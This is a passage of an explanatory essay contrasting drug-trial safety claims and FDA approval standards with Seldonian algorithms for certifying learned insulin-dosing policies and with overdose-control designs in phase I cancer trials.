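# Average safety and individual risk: what drug trials teach about certifying learned policies

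## Two probabilities in a drug safety claim

Before a company may sell a new drug in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to find that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The main evidence comes from clinical trials, which compare groups of patients and are best at measuring average effects. Even when trials establish with high confidence that a drug's average effect is good, the drug can still seriously harm some of the people who take it.

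The difference between average safety and individual risk also matters for machine learning. Engineers now let programs choose policies from data. A policy is a rule that turns observations into actions, such as setting an insulin dose from blood sugar readings. One family of methods, Seldonian algorithms, returns policies with a guarantee that, with high confidence, an average measure of harm stays within a limit the user sets. Medicine has decades of experience with similar claims.

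A drug safety claim such as "95% confidence that at most 2 patients in 1,000 suffer serious harm from the drug" contains two probabilities. The 95% describes the strength of the evidence, while the 2 in 1,000 is an upper limit on the rate of serious harm among patients. Most problems with such claims start when someone mistakes one number for the other.

### What a randomized trial estimates

In a randomized trial, researchers assign patients by chance to the new drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo or an existing treatment, and then compare how the groups fare. When patients or their doctors choose the drug instead, those who take it usually differ from other patients in ways that affect their health. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, and these tend to shrink as the trial grows.

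Statisticians define the quantity that the trial estimates by giving each patient two potential outcomes: Y(1), the outcome with the drug, and Y(0), the outcome without it. The difference between them is the drug's effect on that person. The average effect, as the primer *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials* defines it, is the mean outcome if everyone received the treatment minus the mean outcome if no one did:

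average effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Here E is the mean over the population. The patients on the drug are a random sample of all patients in the trial, so their mean outcome estimates E[Y(1)]. Likewise, the comparison group's mean outcome estimates E[Y(0)].

A trial cannot directly observe a treatment's effect on one person. Van Buuren's *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of a patient called Joyce, who would live another four years with the standard treatment but only one year with a new operation. If she gets the standard treatment, her doctors never learn how long she would have lived with the operation. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, which van Buuren credits to Donald Rubin's 1974 work and Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). A bigger trial does not help, because each additional patient also has one observed outcome and one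 missing outcome. Giving a patient both treatments in turn can help with some chronic conditions, if the patient returns to the same starting state in between, but this is impossible when the outcome is death.

### How a confidence bound works

Suppose that a drug can cause a serious injury that never occurs without it. In a trial, 1,500 patients take the drug and none suffers the injury. The best single estimate of the injury rate is zero, but a rate of 1 in 10,000 would very probably have produced the same result. The researchers can instead report a confidence bound, an upper limit on the true rate that is computed from the data and holds with a stated confidence.

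If the true injury rate is p, the chance that none of the 1,500 patients suffers the injury is (1 − p)^1500. For p = 0.002, or 2 in 1,000, that is 0.998^1500, which is just under 0.05. So if the true rate were 2 in 1,000 or higher, a trial of this size would have no injuries less than 5% of the time, and the researchers can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2 in 1,000. If one patient had suffered the injury, they would have needed about 2,400 patients to support the same statement.

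The 95% describes the procedure that produces the bound. If researchers repeated the trial many times with fresh patients and computed a new bound each time, at least 95% of the bounds would lie at or above the true rate. The permitted share of failures is usually written δ, so the confidence level is 1 − δ, and here δ is 0.05. This guarantee is weaker than a 95% probability that this particular drug meets the limit, which also depends on how plausible a high injury rate was before the trial. The confidence level also doesn't limit how far the true rate can exceed the bound when the bound fails, though large misses are much rarer than small ones. If the true rate were 5 in 1,000, a trial of 1,500 patients would show no injuries about once in 1,800 tries.

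All of this assumes that future users resemble the patients in the trial. If the trial excluded people with kidney disease, the bound does not cover them.

### Misleading evidence, individual risk and individual harm

If a million people take the drug, up to 2,000 of them may suffer the injury even if the claim is true. The 5% is the chance that the trial led the researchers to a wrong conclusion about the rate. It does not mean that 50,000 users are in danger, or that each user has a 95% chance of being safe. A larger trial might raise the confidence to 99.9%, but the drug could still injure up to 2,000 people.

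People easily make this mistake. Kucharski's *The popularity of the average* describes an experiment in which Sam Zhang and colleagues showed readers hypothetical results on violent video games and aggression. Increasing the number of players from 100 to 800 narrows the error bars around the average difference between the groups, but individual players' scores vary as much as before. Many readers, including some experts, took the narrower bars to mean that they could now predict a single player's score.

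Individual risk is the probability of a bad outcome for one person, given what is known about that person. A group's risk is the arithmetic mean of its members' risks, as *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) explains for criminal offenders. Very different sets of risks can have the same mean. An injury rate of 2 in 1,000 could come from a drug that gives every user a 2 in 1,000 risk, or from one that injures one in five of the 1% of users who carry some gene variant and nobody else. Among a million users, the second drug would injure 2,000 of the 10,000 carriers. *Graphing and reporting heterogeneous treatment effects through reference classes* notes that patients' underlying risk of a bad outcome is highly skewed in many diseases, so the average may describe individual patients poorly.

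Because the definition includes the words "given what is known", a person's risk can change when more is learned about them. A user of the second drug faces a risk of 2 in 1,000 before a genetic test and either 1 in 5 or zero after it, though nothing in the user's body has changed. Whether a person also has a risk that doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge is a philosophical question. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) surveys the possible meanings of individual risk, which depend on whether probability is understood as a frequency in a group, a personal degree of belief, a physical tendency or something else. A doctor choosing a treatment can act only on what is known, so the practical definition is enough here.

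Individual harm is an event that happens when a person's outcome is worse than it would have been without the treatment. For cases with several treatments, *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) proposes comparing the outcome with the one under the existing standard of care instead. A patient with a 1 in 5 risk may escape the harm that a patient with a tiny risk suffers. The harm rate is the share of a population that is harmed. In the worked example, every injury counted as harm because the injury never occurs without the drug. But most bad outcomes can also occur without the drug. Some heart attacks among a drug's users would have happened anyway, and the drug prevented others.

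Suppose that eight people have depression. Four would still be depressed after some weeks if all eight took a treatment, and four would still be depressed if none did, so the average effect is zero. The treatment may do nothing to anyone, or it may cure the four who would have stayed ill and keep ill the four who would have recovered, harming half of the group. *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials* makes the general point that a treatment with no average effect may still help and harm substantial numbers of people. A standard trial cannot distinguish between the two possibilities in this example. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains that a trial reveals how outcomes are distributed with and without the treatment, but not which outcome in one group corresponds to which in the other. The data therefore generally yield only bounds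 on the harm rate.

### What US approval requires

Since 1962, US law has required "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective. The statute defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, on which qualified experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect when patients use it as labeled. The law names no error rate. By convention, companies test the hypothesis that the drug has no benefit at a one-sided significance level of 0.025, which means that a drug with no effect on the trial's main outcome would pass by luck in at most 2.5% of trials. (Researchers often describe the same test as two-sided at 0.05, with the result in the drug's favor.)

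For decades the FDA typically asked for at least two such trials, "each convincing on its own", in a phrase that *True and false positive rates for different criteria of evaluating statistical evidence* quotes from the agency. If the two trials are independent, a useless drug passes both with probability

0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625

or once in 1,600 tries. A single trial lets the useless drug through once in 40.

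The arithmetic assumes that the company runs exactly two trials. *Regulators, Pivotal Clinical Trials, and Drug Regulation in the Age of COVID-19* notes that US law sets no minimum share of trials that must succeed, so a company could in theory keep running them until it had two good results. Of the trials that companies submitted to the FDA for 12 antidepressants between 1987 and 2004, about half were negative. If a company runs four trials of a useless drug, the chance that at least two succeed rises to about 1 in 276. The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent, but two trials of identical design may share a flaw.

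The chance that a useless drug passes a trial also differs from the share of passing drugs that are useless. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. After one trial each, 90 working drugs and about 22 of the 900 useless ones have passed, so roughly a fifth of the drugs that passed are useless. After two trials each, 81 working drugs and, on average, fewer than one useless drug have passed both.

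### The move to a single trial

In 1997, Congress also allowed the FDA to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial together with "confirmatory evidence". The agency has used this option widely. *Regulators, Pivotal Clinical Trials, and Drug Regulation in the Age of COVID-19* reports that the share of new drugs approved on two pivotal trials (the main trials behind an application) fell from 81% to 53% between 1995 and 2017. According to BioPharma Dive, more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 reached the market on the basis of one pivotal trial. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 on, approvals were most often based on one study.

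In February 2026, two FDA leaders declared one pivotal trial the general rule for drug approval (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). They granted that a second trial cuts false positives from 250 to 6 in 10,000, but argued that it matters most when companies test substances whose biology nobody understands. They wrote that modern developers can also show that a drug hits its target and changes the expected biological markers, and that two trials with a poor comparison group mislead as easily as one. They kept the option of requiring more trials, for example when a drug's mechanism is vague or its measured benefit is short-term.

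Whether one trial is now the official default is less clear. STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs* reported that the change would take effect only after the agency updated its guidance. Makary resigned as commissioner on May 12, and Turow's *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (2026) warned that a successor could easily reverse a policy announced in a journal article. In June the agency issued a draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), reads it as making one trial plus confirmatory evidence the new default. In August the FDA still listed it as a draft, "not for implementation". One trial is therefore common practice and the agency's declared direction, but the statute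 is unchanged and the 1998 two-trial guidance has not yet been replaced.

Makary told STAT that one well-designed trial can have the same statistical power as two. That is defensible, but it leaves out the significance threshold the single trial has to meet. Zhan, Kunz and Stallard (2022), in *Should the two‐trial paradigm still be the gold standard in drug assessment?*, compared two separate trials with one trial that pools the same patients. When the drug works equally well in both populations, the pooled trial has more power and better protection against error, provided that its threshold is 0.000625, which is forty times stricter than 0.025. The FDA sets no such level in its draft. It warns that 0.025 may be too lax for a single trial when the drug was unlikely to work, and it allows a looser level in some cases. Confirmatory evidence may well make up the difference, but it has no error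 rate that could be multiplied by the trial's.

A second drawback of pooling, which Zhan and colleagues also point out, is that the pooled trial tests only the average effect across the two populations. With trials of equal size, the two results, each measured in standard errors, must add up to at least about 4.56. A drug that scores 4.6 in one population and zero in the other therefore passes, but the two-trial rule would reject it because it requires at least 1.96 in each.

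### Safety as a judgment

The numerical requirements in this standard all concern benefit. For safety, the FDA draft assumes that all drugs have adverse effects, and it equates a safe drug with one whose benefits outweigh its risks under the labeled conditions of use. Reviewers also weigh uncertainty, and may ask for a larger and more certain benefit from a more dangerous drug. But there is ordinarily no fixed limit on the rate of harm, and no δ limiting the chance of missing a breach, although the agency did once set a formal statistical limit for the heart risk of diabetes drugs. An approval therefore combines a two-layer claim about average benefit with an expert judgment about harm. The claim about 2 patients in 1,000 is more exact than anything an approval ordinarily certifies.

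This is partly because of how trials are designed. Companies choose a trial's size mainly to detect the benefit, and according to the draft, a trial large enough to prove effectiveness may have too few patients, or follow them too briefly, to settle whether the drug is safe. The agency can ask for a bigger or longer trial, or require further studies after approval. If an injury affects 1 user in 10,000, there is an 86% chance that none of 1,500 trial patients will have it, but about 100 in a million users would.

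## Insulin dosing by a learning algorithm

A Seldonian algorithm comes with a numerical limit on harm and a permitted error rate, which an ordinary drug approval does not. The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) proposed a general framework for designing such algorithms and tested one on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes too little insulin.

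People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin to lower their blood sugar. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which damages health over time, while too much causes low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma and even death. No dosing policy rules out low blood sugar, so requiring that it never occur would exclude every policy. The researchers instead required high confidence that a new policy would not make low blood sugar worse on average.

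### The guarantee, symbol by symbol

A Seldonian algorithm has to satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the whole dataset, for example 100 days of one patient's doses and blood sugar readings. The algorithm, a, takes a dataset and returns a policy, so a(D) is the policy it returns for D. The function g gives every policy a number that measures its harm against a limit, and a policy breaches the limit if its number is above zero. The user chooses δ, the permitted error rate.

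For dosing policies, Thomas and colleagues define g by comparison with the policy already in use. Let θ₀ be the old policy, θ a new one, H the record of one episode and h(H) the harm score that the user assigns to that record. Then

g(θ) = E[h(H) | θ] − E[h(H) | θ₀]

This has the same form as the average effect in a drug trial, with the new policy as the treatment and the old one as the comparison. If g is zero or less, the new policy causes no more harm per episode, on average, than the old one. The user has to recognize harm in a record, but doesn't need to know which policies cause it.

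The dataset is the only source of randomness in the guarantee. Meals and blood sugar vary from day to day, but g already averages over that variation, so each policy has one fixed value of g and is either acceptable or not. Thomas and colleagues considered but rejected requiring a high probability that a particular policy is safe, because that probability can only be 0 or 1. The policy that the algorithm returns varies because another 100 days would have produced different data. If someone collected many 100-day datasets in the same way and ran the algorithm on each, at most about 5% of the runs would return a policy that breaches the limit, for δ = 0.05.

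### Candidate selection and the safety test

A Seldonian algorithm may also return "no solution found", in which case the patient keeps the old policy and nothing gets worse. An algorithm that always returned this would meet the guarantee but be useless, so the designer must build one that returns good policies as often as the data allow.

UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from the University of Massachusetts, where most of the team worked, describes one design. The algorithm first splits the data into two parts. In candidate selection, it uses the first part to choose a single policy, the one with the best estimated performance among those likely to pass the safety test. The safety test then uses the second part to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's g:

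upper bound = mean + t × (standard deviation / √m)

Here the mean and standard deviation are calculated from m separate estimates of g, and t is a multiplier from a standard statistical table, about 1.65 for 95% confidence when m is large. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

Suppose a candidate appears to lower the daily harm score by 0.5 points, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 3. With 50 days of test data, the upper bound is about +0.2, so the candidate fails. With 200 days and the same averages, the bound is about −0.15, so the candidate passes.

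The split prevents the algorithm from testing a policy on the same data used to select it. Among many policies, some will look safe by luck, and candidate selection tends to pick them. The second part of the data played no role in the selection, so it gives a fair test. The guarantee therefore holds however the algorithm selects its candidate, as long as the selection never uses the test data. The test is not specific to insulin, and researchers have since applied it to a language model.

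The bound above assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such assumptions quasi-Seldonian. The insulin algorithm is one of them, so its 95% confidence level is approximate. Stricter bounds don't assume normality, but they often need an impractical amount of data.

The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns a harmful policy across all datasets, including those for which it finds no solution. It doesn't limit the share of returned policies that are harmful. If every available policy is worse than the old one, every policy the algorithm returns is harmful, even though it returns one in at most 5% of runs. Similarly, in drug trials, the chance that a useless drug passes is different from the share of passing drugs that are useless.

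### The experiment on simulated patients

Thomas and colleagues used a simulator of human metabolism that the FDA accepts as a substitute for animal trials in early tests of diabetes treatments. Each episode was one day, with three meals of random size at random times. Before each meal, a formula set the insulin dose:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR

A doctor adjusts CF and CR for each patient, and lower values mean more insulin. For example, if CR is 10 and CF is 15, a patient who is 30 points above the target and about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrates injects 30/15 + 60/10 = 8 units.

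For the first simulated patient, adult#003, the researchers assumed that a doctor had narrowed CR to between 8.5 and 11 and CF to between 10 and 15. The patient used a random pair of settings from these ranges each day, because an algorithm cannot learn about settings the patient never tries. The ranges included good settings, with CR near 10, as well as settings with CR near 8.5 that often caused low blood sugar.

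The algorithm could choose among 27 narrower distributions of settings, each covering a quarter of the original area. Because there were so few options, it tested all 27 on the same days instead of splitting the data. It estimated the harm of each by importance sampling, which reweights data from an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. Here, the days whose settings fell inside the new area all get equal weight, so the basic estimate is the average over those days. About 25 of every 100 days count toward each option. The estimate also used predictions from a model of a similar patient to reduce noise.

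If the algorithm tested each of 27 options at δ = 0.05, its chance of returning a harmful policy could be far above 5%, much as a company could get a useless drug approved by running enough trials. The algorithm therefore computes 28 confidence bounds, one for the old policy and one for each option, and allows each an error rate of 0.05/28, or about 0.18%. These error rates add up to 5%, so all the bounds hold at once with at least 95% confidence. An option passes if the upper bound on its harm is no higher than the lower bound on the old policy's harm. Among the options that pass, the algorithm returns the one with the best estimated overall blood sugar control.

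The researchers ran 200 trials for each amount of data, from 5 days to a year. The algorithm sometimes returned a new policy with as little as a month of data, and always did with about five months or more. None of these policies increased low blood sugar. By the calculation used for drug injuries, 200 trials without a breach give 95% confidence that the breach rate for this patient and amount of data is below 1.5%.

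The researchers also ran the algorithm without the safety constraint, so that it always returned the policy with the best estimated control. Although its objective penalized low blood sugar twice as heavily as upward deviations of the same size, with little data it often returned policies that led to more low blood sugar. It needed roughly 75 days of data before at least 95% of its policies avoided this, about when the Seldonian algorithm began to return solutions frequently. The safety test therefore helped most in the early weeks, when it mainly blocked changes that the data could not yet support. The experiment isolates the effect of the test, but doesn't show that the resulting doses are better than those of existing treatments.

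Time with high blood sugar rose under both algorithms because neither had a constraint on it. For this patient and these ranges, changes that reduced time with low blood sugar increased time with high blood sugar, and vice versa. When the researchers constrained time with high blood sugar instead, the algorithm found no solution in any of 32 further trials. Each of the 27 options would have either increased that time or worsened overall control. From a different, poorly chosen starting range, the algorithm reduced time with both low and high blood sugar.

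Thomas and colleagues then repeated the experiment on all ten adults in the simulator, with 32 trials each and four definitions of harm. They report breach rates well below 5% in every case. The evidence for each of these patients is weaker than for the first patient, because even 32 trials without a breach are compatible with a breach rate of almost 9%. With the constraint on high blood sugar, the algorithm typically found no solution for eight of the ten adults.

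The Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment*, a later example by the same research group, does split the data. It uses a different simulator and one simulated patient, chosen because many of the others reached impossible blood sugar levels within hours at all reasonable settings. In 100 trials for each amount of data, the algorithm never returned a policy that breached the limit. It first found solutions with about 15 days of data, but needed about 1,000 days (almost three years) to find one in every trial. The researchers set the limit using 5,000 simulated days under the old policy, far more than a real patient could supply.

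Real data also contain errors, such as when a patient forgets to log a meal. Ozisik and Thomas showed that a single false record can badly violate the guarantees of some safety tests (*Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*). Importance sampling can give one record a very large weight, so a false record of a good outcome may let a harmful policy pass. They designed a more robust test, but it requires an upper limit on the number of corrupted records.

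### Days in place of patients

A drug trial averages outcomes over patients. The insulin experiment uses data from only one patient and averages outcomes over that patient's days, so each day corresponds to one patient in a drug trial. The patient's future days correspond to the drug's future users, and they have to resemble the recorded days. If the patient falls ill or takes up running, the guarantee may no longer apply.

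Thomas and colleagues describe this as a personalized guarantee, in contrast to studies that show a benefit across a population. It is stronger than a drug claim in one important way, since benefits to other patients cannot make up for harm to this one. But good days can still make up for bad ones. Suppose that a day with mild low blood sugar scores 1 point of harm and a dangerous day scores 20. Two policies might then produce the following results per 100 days:

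| Policy | Days without harm | Mild days | Dangerous days | Mean harm per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 38 | 60 | 2 | 1.0 |
| New | 76 | 20 | 4 | 1.0 |

The new policy doubles the number of dangerous days, but g is zero, so it meets the limit. If it also cut the mild days from 20 to 10, its mean harm would fall to 0.9. Given enough data, it would then almost certainly pass the safety test.

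The harm score in the main experiment allows similar trades. It penalizes every reading below 108 milligrams per deciliter by the square of its distance from 108, so one minute at 40, which is dangerously low, counts as much as about 14 minutes at 90. A reading of 90 is not low by the study's threshold of 70. The Seldonian algorithm's policies also reduced the time spent at or below 70, but the guarantee did not require this.

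A user who worries about dangerous days can score those days 1 and all others 0. The guarantee then concerns how often dangerous days occur, so it is much closer to the claim about 2 patients in 1,000. This scoring usually requires more data, because most days contain little information about the harm. When Thomas and colleagues scored only the time blood glucose was at or below 70, the algorithm needed more days to find solutions. The guarantee still permits dangerous days, as long as they become no more frequent on average.

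The permitted error rate, δ, applies to each run of the algorithm. A drug company runs its trials once for everyone, but a personalized algorithm runs separately on each patient's data. If a clinic used the algorithm for 1,000 patients with δ = 0.05, up to 50 of them, on average, could receive a policy that increases their expected harm. The guarantee does not limit the size of that increase.

### How the FDA authorizes insulin-dosing software

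Thomas and colleagues did not intend their algorithm for patients, and they called for more realistic simulations before any clinical use. Software that doses insulin automatically has been on the US market for years. The FDA authorized Tandem's Control-IQ in December 2019. It set out the requirements for similar products in *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). Such a controller reads a glucose sensor, calculates a dose and commands an insulin pump to deliver it.

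The order contains no counterpart to g or δ. A company must submit clinical data that represent the intended users and realistic conditions, and the performance must be "appropriate, as determined by FDA". As with drugs, the decision about safety is a judgment. Trial results are usually averages over people. The iLet controller, for example, needs only the user's body mass to start. The medical-software firm Innolitics reports that with iLet the share of time with blood sugar in the target range rose by 12 percentage points and the time below 54 fell slightly. These averages don't show how many users got worse.

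The FDA also requires protections that work on individual days. The software must keep treatment safe when it loses contact with the sensor or pump, and it must log its commands, alarms and malfunctions. According to Innolitics, the Omnipod 5 controller delivers no more than a preprogrammed background dose after 20 minutes without sensor data. A Seldonian safety test provides no such protection, because it runs before the policy is in use and checks only an average. Companies must also show in a study that the intended users can operate the device safely.

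When the FDA authorized Control-IQ, it warned that the system could still calculate doses incorrectly or deliver them late, as Health Data Management's *FDA clears interoperable automated glycemic controller* reported. The agency can require companies to collect data after approval to look for rare injuries, and Innolitics (2019) notes that the FDA ordered such a study for Control-IQ. The FDA also requires labels to name any population for which the device is unsafe, and to advise against use in children unless evidence shows that it is safe for them.

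The simulated task, in which an algorithm suggests new settings from past data, is closer to another type of device: software that recommends changes to insulin therapy. Under the rule reproduced in Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1358*, this software may not dose automatically, and companies must state how many data points it needs, and over what period, to make accurate recommendations. A Seldonian algorithm could partly meet this data requirement case by case, because it returns "no solution found" when it has too little data. The company would still need clinical evidence that the recommendations are valid.

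### Changes planned in advance

A learned policy may change whenever new data arrive, but the FDA reviews a particular version of a device. The agency therefore lets companies submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device, describing the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one. Other changes may still require one, as Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains. The FDA finalized its advice on such plans for AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and now lists a version from August 2025.

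Companies can also continue to submit each version separately. The FDA cleared the Omnipod 6 algorithm on June 29, 2026, and its *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database lists a human trial for the algorithm but no authorized change plan. According to Innolitics, an earlier Omnipod 5 update that changed only the specifications for compatible glucose sensors also had its own clearance.

A change plan could require every newly learned policy to pass a Seldonian safety test. However, the test's error rate, δ, applies to each run. Thomas and colleagues point out that after k runs, the chance of having returned at least one harmful policy can be as high as k × δ. With monthly updates and δ = 0.05, that limit reaches 60% within a year. The company could keep the yearly limit at 5% by dividing δ by 12, to about 0.4% per test, but the algorithm would then need more data before it could change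 the policy.

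## Finding a tolerable dose in cancer trials

When doctors first give a new cancer drug to people, they have no human data to help them choose a dose. A Seldonian safety test would return "no solution found", but the doctors still have to pick a starting dose. These first-in-human studies, called phase I trials, usually enroll patients with advanced cancer who have no standard treatments left. The researchers begin with a low dose and decide after each patient or small group whether to raise it. They mainly want to find a dose for later trials.

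Researchers base dosing decisions on side effects, which they can assess after one treatment cycle of three to six weeks. It can take months or years to learn whether a drug shrinks tumors or prolongs life. Researchers generally assume that a higher dose is both more effective and more toxic, so they look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate.

A side effect that is bad enough to count against a dose is a dose-limiting toxicity. The trial's protocol defines it in advance, typically as a severe or life-threatening reaction during the first cycle. The maximum tolerated dose is the dose at which a chosen share of patients, the target rate, would have such a toxicity:

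P(dose-limiting toxicity | dose = maximum tolerated dose) = target rate

The maximum tolerated dose is the dose expected to cause unacceptable toxicity in a target percentage of patients. The term is misleading because the target is often 33%, which means that about 33 of every 100 patients who receive the dose do not tolerate it. Researchers choose a higher target when the toxicity is reversible and a lower one when it is life-threatening (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2010, *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*).

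The traditional way to look for this dose is the 3+3 design, in which three patients receive the same dose. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three receive a higher dose. If one does, three more receive the same dose, and if two or three do, the dose is too high. In *Toxicity-dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017) object that this design has no explicit target rate and ignores much of the trial's data when it sets the next dose.

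### Escalation with overdose control

Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998), in *Cancer phase I clinical trials*, proposed escalation with overdose control, a method that uses all the results so far to choose each dose. It approaches the maximum tolerated dose as fast as possible while limiting the predicted share of patients who receive an overdose, meaning any dose above the maximum tolerated one. One trial used the method to test fluorouracil at doses between 140 and 425 milligrams per square meter of body surface, together with two other drugs, with a target rate of dose-limiting toxicity of one third.

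The researchers start with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believe about the drug before the trial. It covers two unknown numbers, the maximum tolerated dose and the risk of toxicity at the lowest dose. For fluorouracil, the prior treated every maximum tolerated dose between 140 and 425 as equally likely, and every risk at the lowest dose between zero and one third. Together, the two numbers fix a curve that relates dose to risk:

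risk at dose x = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

Here b is positive, so the risk rises with the dose. The first patient receives the lowest dose, and the trial should stop if that patient has a dose-limiting toxicity. Otherwise, the researchers update the distribution by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of curves that predicted the patient's outcome well and lowers the probability of those that predicted it badly. They then give the next patient the dose that has a 25% probability of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose, and update again after that patient's result.

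Wheeler (2016), in *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control*, simulated a 40-patient trial with the fluorouracil settings. The first patient received 140, the lowest dose. The second received 211, a quarter of the way up the range, because a result at the lowest dose gives no information yet about where in the range the maximum tolerated dose lies. The third received 243. None of the first ten patients had a toxicity. The eleventh received 336 and had one, and the twelfth received 320.

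The cutoff of 0.25 reflects a judgment that an overdose is three times as bad as an underdose of the same size. At the chosen dose, a slight increase has a 25% chance of worsening an overdose and a 75% chance of reducing an underdose. If overdosing counts three times as much, these effects cancel, so no other dose has a lower expected loss.

### Why 25% is not the patient's risk

The 25% is the probability that the dose exceeds the maximum tolerated dose. A patient can have a dose-limiting toxicity whether or not the dose exceeds that maximum, so the patient's risk of toxicity may be higher or lower than 25%.

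Suppose that two drugs are in trials with a target rate of one third, and that the next dose of each has a 25% probability of being an overdose. In both cases the patient's risk would be 50% if the dose is an overdose. If it is not, the first drug's dose is far below the maximum tolerated one and carries a risk of 10%, while the second drug's dose is exactly right and carries a risk of one third. The patients' overall risks are then

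first drug: 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 20%

second drug: 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.333 = 37.5%

Both doses meet the 0.25 limit. As results accumulate, the range of plausible values narrows and the chosen dose approaches the maximum tolerated dose. The patient's risk then approaches 33%. The probability of an overdose is still 25%, but any overdose is likely to be small.

In Wheeler's simulated trial, the true maximum tolerated dose was 300. Nine of the 40 patients received more than that, and four of them had a dose-limiting toxicity. Another 13 toxicities occurred among the 31 patients who received 300 or less. The total of 17 was unlucky, since the true risks at the doses given add up to only about 10 expected toxicities. The method lowered the dose as toxicities occurred, and the last patient received 214, which had a true risk of about 16%, half the target rate.

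Each dose therefore comes with a 75% probability that at most a third of patients would have a dose-limiting toxicity at that dose. This Bayesian probability holds on average across drugs whose maximum tolerated doses are spread out as the prior assumes, whereas a 75% confidence level would have to hold for every drug, whatever its true maximum tolerated dose. With the fluorouracil settings, the second patient receives 211 in every trial that continues past the first. That is always an overdose if the drug's maximum tolerated dose is 165, and never one if it is 300. Tighiouart and Rogatko acknowledge that the protection depends on how good the prior is. They note that if the prior is flat and the true maximum tolerated dose is close to the starting dose, the estimate takes many patients to settle there.

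### Judging the procedure by simulation

A real trial never reveals the true maximum tolerated dose, so it cannot show how many patients received an overdose. Statisticians test dose-finding methods on simulated patients instead. They choose a true curve relating dose to risk and run a trial on a computer, in which toxicities occur at random according to the curve. They repeat this, often 1,000 times, and record how many patients received overdoses or had toxicities and how close the final recommendation came to the right dose. Then they start again with another curve. Like a confidence level, the resulting frequencies describe how the procedure behaves for a given drug, but they hold only for the simulated curves.

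Babb and colleagues compared their method, overdose control, with seven others. One was a version of the continual reassessment method, an earlier Bayesian design that gives each patient the current best estimate of the maximum tolerated dose. Overdose control gave fewer patients an overdose and caused fewer toxicities than this version, and it estimated the maximum tolerated dose about as accurately.

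Later comparisons were less favorable. Wheeler and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials of 40 patients for each of ten curves. The original method, with its cutoff fixed at 0.25, caused the fewest toxicities on average, but its final estimates were usually less accurate than those of versions whose cutoff rises to 0.5 during the trial. When the recommended dose was the one the next patient would have received, it tended to be too low.

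With a fixed cutoff, the dose never goes up straight after a toxicity, but Wheeler proved that it can if the cutoff rises regardless of the results. Late in his simulated trial, raising the cutoff by 0.04 or 0.05, as real trials have done, was sometimes enough to cause this. In simulations by Wheeler and colleagues, fewer than 1% of the scheduled increases led to a higher dose after a toxicity, but when the trial could use only six fixed doses, each such mistake meant a jump of 50 milligrams per square meter. They proposed raising the cutoff only after patients without a toxicity, which prevents these mistakes.

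The FDA has not always accepted the method. In June 2012, it rejected a trial plan that used overdose control. It required the investigators to use accelerated titration instead, a variant of the 3+3 design that treats one patient per dose until the first moderate side effect. The agency also told them not to raise the dose if a third of the patients at the current dose had dose-limiting toxicities, even if the model's recommended dose was higher. This rule is based on toxicities that doctors have already seen, so it still works when the prior or the curve is wrong.

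*Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* (Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues, 2015) compared the two designs in nine simulated scenarios, with 1,000 trials each. In every scenario, overdose control gave a larger share of patients a dose within 15% of the right one. When the drug was very toxic, nearly half of the patients had dose-limiting toxicities under some versions of accelerated titration. But those versions started at the maximum tolerated dose, while overdose control started lower, so this part of the comparison favored the researchers' own method.

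Simulation is still the standard test, and the results still depend on the scenario. *A model-assisted design for phase I oncology drug combination trials incorporating backfill* (2026) compares an earlier design with an extension that places extra patients at doses no higher than the maximum tolerated dose. The earlier design did consistently better in five scenarios.

### Raising the cutoff

Only three of 1,235 phase I cancer trials published between 1991 and 2006 used the original method, according to a review cited by Wheeler and colleagues. The method's cutoff became more common through a design called the Bayesian logistic regression model. Trials using this design choose from a fixed list of doses and rule out any whose probability of being too toxic exceeds a limit, usually 0.25. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* describes a trial of the lung cancer drug ceritinib that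 used a 25% limit.

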